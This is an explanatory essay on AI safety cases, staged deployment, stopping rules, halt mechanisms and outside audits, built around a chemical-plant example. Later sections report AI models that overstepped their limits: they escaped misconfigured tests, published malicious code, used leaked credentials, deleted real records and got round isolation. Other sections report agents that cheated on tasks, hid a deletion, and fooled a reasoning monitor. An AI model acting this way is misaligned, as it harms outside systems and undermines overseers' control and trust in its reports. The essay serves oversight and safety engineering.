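Suppose the owner of the hypothetical chemical plant has 200 identical vessels and wants the AI controller on all of them. Under the old controller, the pressure in each vessel rises dangerously once every five years on average, and protection fails to prevent a burst in 1 in 2,000 of these rises.

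| Part of the case | What the owner writes |
|---|---|
| Claim | A vessel with the AI controller bursts no more often than one with the old controller |
| Baseline | The old controller, with today's staff, feed and protection |
| Argument | Bursts a year equal dangerous rises a year times the share that protection misses. If neither number goes up, bursts don't either |
| Evidence on rises | Counts from vessels running under the AI |
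| Evidence on protection | 6,000 simulated rises that the AI's own mistakes caused, with no burst |
| Assumptions | The AI can't change the trip's settings, operators still test the trip every month, and a burst does no more harm than before |
| Events that defeat the claim | Somebody connects the AI's network to the trip, operators skip a test, the AI makes a mistake that the trip's sensor can't detect, or the supplier changes the model |

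If a technician plugs a cable into the wrong socket and connects the AI to the trip, the 6,000 simulations no longer support the claim, because the trip's settings stayed the same in all of them. The owner should go back to the old controller until someone removes the connection, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. A change of model may be harder to notice. Lee and colleagues point out that suppliers can update a proprietary language model without the agreement of the organisation using it.

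Combining two pieces of evidence also lowers confidence. If the bounds on rises and on protection each have a 5% chance of being wrong, the owner can claim only 90% confidence that both are right. Restoring 95% would take about 7,400 simulated rises instead of 6,000, and a longer count of real ones.

### What safety engineers miss in AI safety cases

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that AI companies produce safety cases and that governments consider using them to check compliance with future regulation. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan of the University of York argue that AI safety cases leave out much of established safety case practice.

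Their main complaint is that AI developers tend to write the safety case too late, after training the model. Aerospace engineers start one during design and maintain it until the system is retired. They make an engine safe through decisions throughout its development, and a bird-strike test is only one step. AI developers tend to conclude that a model is safe because their tests found nothing wrong.

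Feakins and his co-authors also found gaps in the reasoning. One published template uses test results to support the claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, without arguing why those results are enough. They warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case merely confirms a decision already made.

To answer this criticism, a developer would have to identify hazards before training, record the changes it made in response, set an acceptable level of risk and keep updating the safety case after release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, accepts part of this. It calls for structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard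 to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

The criticism is right about the missing arguments, but an earlier start may help less with AI than with aircraft. An engineer can calculate how much stronger a thicker turbine blade will be, whereas a developer who changes the training data usually has to train the model to find out the effect. The argument for an AI system therefore has to rely more on tests.

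### Raising exposure in stages

The owner's case still has no count of how often pressure rises under the AI's control. Running the AI alongside the old controller, without letting it act, can reveal some mistakes, but someone eventually has to let it move the valves. In a staged release, the AI first does this in narrow conditions, with few vessels and a familiar product, and its use expands as the upper confidence bound on its failure rate falls.

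| Stage | Vessels under the AI for a year | Vessel-years by the end | Most rises allowed so far | 95% upper bound with that many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 0.47 a year |
| 2 | 40 | 50 | 4 | 0.18 a year |

With one rise in stage 1, the AI could still be more than twice as bad as the old controller. The owner accepts that uncertainty for 40 vessels but not for 200. With four rises by the end of stage 2, the bound would be below the baseline of 0.2, and the AI could then run every vessel.

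The stopping rule follows from the table. Staff put the old controller back after the second rise in stage 1, the fifth rise overall, any burst, or any event on the list that defeats the claim.

| True yearly rate with the AI | Chance of passing stage 1 | Chance of reaching all 200 vessels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 91% | 83% |
| 0.1 | 74% | 39% |
| 0.2, the same as now | 41% | 2.5% |
| 0.4 | 9% | About 1 in 70,000 |

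This plan almost never lets a dangerous AI through, but it also rejects most AIs that would halve the number of rises. A longer second stage would reject fewer of them.

The rule also limits harm during the trial. However bad the AI is, the trial ends by the fifth rise, and five rises together have about a 1 in 400 chance of causing a burst. The old controller would have had about ten rises in 50 vessel-years. An AI ten times as bad as the old controller would lose its permission at its second rise, after about five weeks on average.

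The owner has to set the rule before the trial starts. An AI slightly worse than the old controller has just under a 5% chance of passing a single test at 95% confidence. If the owner instead keeps checking the count and expands deployment as soon as the bound falls below 0.2, that AI has about a 12% chance of passing at some point in the first 50 vessel-years. People can also explain away a bad result, for instance by blaming the second rise on a faulty gauge. They may be right, but they should decide before the trial which rises count.

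Counting continues after full release. If an update raised the AI's rate from 0.05 to 0.4 rises per vessel per year, the 200 vessels would have nearly seven rises a month instead of less than one. But the owner can withdraw the AI only if the old controllers are still connected and the operators still know how to use them, so the cost of the AI includes maintaining the controllers and keeping the operators trained.

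### Who bears the risk during the learning period

The people living near the first ten vessels bear the risk of the trial, while the owner gets the extra product and everyone else benefits from the evidence. The owner could ask staff for their consent but can't realistically ask a whole town, so a regulator has to decide on its behalf. Under the stopping rule, the neighbours in stage 1 face at most two rises, about as many as the old controllers would have caused.

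Starting at remote sites would put fewer people in danger. But if the remote vessels are newer or have a steadier supply of material, good results there may not carry over to the other vessels.

The limit on harm relies on failures coming one at a time. A shared fault could raise the pressure in all 40 vessels on the same morning, before anyone could apply the rule. If the fault also disabled the trips, many of the vessels could burst. The rule also works badly when harm takes a long time to appear. Doctors may find an interval cancer up to two years after a screening, so a screening programme that waited for these cancers would go on using a bad AI.

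Staged release cannot be used when one failure would be catastrophic, because the first event that could trigger the stopping rule is the disaster itself. A government testing AI in nuclear command could count the false warnings its operators caught, but it could not learn by trial how often the last safeguard before a launch fails. Using the AI at only one missile base would not keep the consequences of a failure small. Some releases also cannot be reversed. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can't recall the copies.

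### When the test environment was not isolated

Developers now use parts of this method for general-purpose AI agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools. After testing a model that could work toward a goal for a long time, OpenAI concluded that evaluations before release "need to be paired with limited, monitored deployment" and the ability to pause or roll back. But even tests before release can harm outsiders if an assumption about the tests is false.

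In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, a model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on released models. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access.

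Claude Mythos 5 published malicious code on PyPI, a public site where programmers get most of their Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, assumed the exercise covered that company, and deleted records.

The implicit safety case for these tests would have been that they endangered nobody outside because the models couldn't reach anybody outside. That assumption was false. The mistake also weakened a second protection, because the instructions repeated the false assumption and so gave the models an excuse to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

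Anthropic doesn't think the instructions fully explain what happened. When its researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the incident because that reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen caught the behaviour in tests. A simple guard on the network connection would not have depended on whether the model treated the systems as real.

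Anthropic's pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. Anthropic has since rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. Anthropic is cautious about applying these figures to real systems.

Correctly configured connections would not have prevented every such incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after the testers deliberately gave it internet access. In July 2026, according to OpenAI, its models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engineers can check for unintended connections before a test starts, but if the agent itself might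 open one, they have to keep checking during the test.

### Why cheating rates are not accident rates

In December 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8%. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

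These rates are far higher than those allowed for high-integrity equipment. If an agent did one such task an hour and every cheat were dangerous, a cheating rate of 0.8% would be 800 times the SIL 1 limit for equipment in continuous use and 800,000 times the SIL 4 limit. A rate of 62.8% would be about 63,000 times the SIL 1 limit. Most cheating isn't dangerous, and guards or people would stop some of it, so the gap in accidents could be much smaller, but nobody can calculate it from the cheating rates.

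Gray Swan's figure is an average over 25 test scenarios, and an agent's real work involves a different mix of tasks. An agent that cheated in 20% of runs of one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 0.8%. It would cheat on 0.02% of a customer's tasks if that scenario made up one task in 1,000, and on nearly 20% if it made up almost all of them.

Cheating can also make other evidence in a safety case unreliable. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. A model that seems to have solved a difficult task may only have exploited a flaw in the test.

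Records from real use don't yet show how often AI agents act against their users' intentions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, keeps a list called *Documented AI Agent Incidents* that contains 44 clear cases. The list doesn't give the number of tasks that agents completed without trouble, so nobody can use it to calculate an incident rate, as they can for Waymo's crashes using its mileage.

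### OpenAI's reviews and halt mechanism

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the company protects against its models from training to release. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), reports three stages. OpenAI first trains and tests a model in isolation, then lets staff use it for real work, and finally releases it to the public. Before each step, the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review.

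This resembles a staged release, except that the kind of exposure changes between stages. In the plant example, a vessel-year in stage 2 is much like one in stage 1. But when OpenAI's staff start using a model, it gains access to the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. However long a model behaves well in isolation, that record can't show how often it would leak files it couldn't reach before. The 3/n rule works only if n counts the same kind of exposure. A developer could treat each new permission as a new first stage, with few users and a count that restarts from zero.

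OpenAI can stop a model's output in research jobs within 35 seconds of a halt order. The mechanism operates outside the researchers' programs, so it works even if a researcher hasn't built in a way to stop. If the central control system fails, the output of frontier models in research jobs also stops.

People may take much longer than 35 seconds to give the order. On 20 September 2026, a research agent used a flaw in its environment to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, monitors noticed within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours. OpenAI now stops a job automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that a flagged process also stops unless staff can confirm within 30 minutes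 that the alert is false. Like the plant's limit on pressure rises, this rule stops the process without anyone having to persuade others first.

Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI itself decides whether the evidence is good enough. An internal safety group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. In aviation, a manufacturer that can't show equal safety has to persuade a regulator.

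### Outside assessors and audits

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to let outsiders examine their work from inside. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) says that six METR staff have access similar to that of Anthropic employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a similar arrangement in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, who will examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring. These groups publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

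Some evidence already suggests that outside review helps. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 records, missed one of its four incidents. The company found the missing records while assembling material to share with METR.

But these assessors work by agreement with the companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and then approved which confidential information it could disclose. An assessor in this position can point out a false assumption but can't refuse permission to deploy.

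According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), a new Illinois law is the first in the United States to require annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers, starting in 2028.

None of the reviews, cheating tests or embedded assessments described here compares a process with AI to the same process without it. The closest comparison in company policies is a threshold that compares how much a model helps an attacker with how much the tools of an earlier year would. An audit of a developer is also poorly suited to this comparison, because a general-purpose model has thousands of uses, each with a different baseline.

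A company using an AI agent could compare it with its own technicians on a particular kind of job. Suppose the technicians delete something important in 1 of every 5,000 server maintenance jobs. The agent would have to complete 15,000 similar jobs without such a mistake to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no worse. The company could start the agent on copies of its servers, move it to a few real ones with good backups, and take away its access if it deleted more than the plan allowed.
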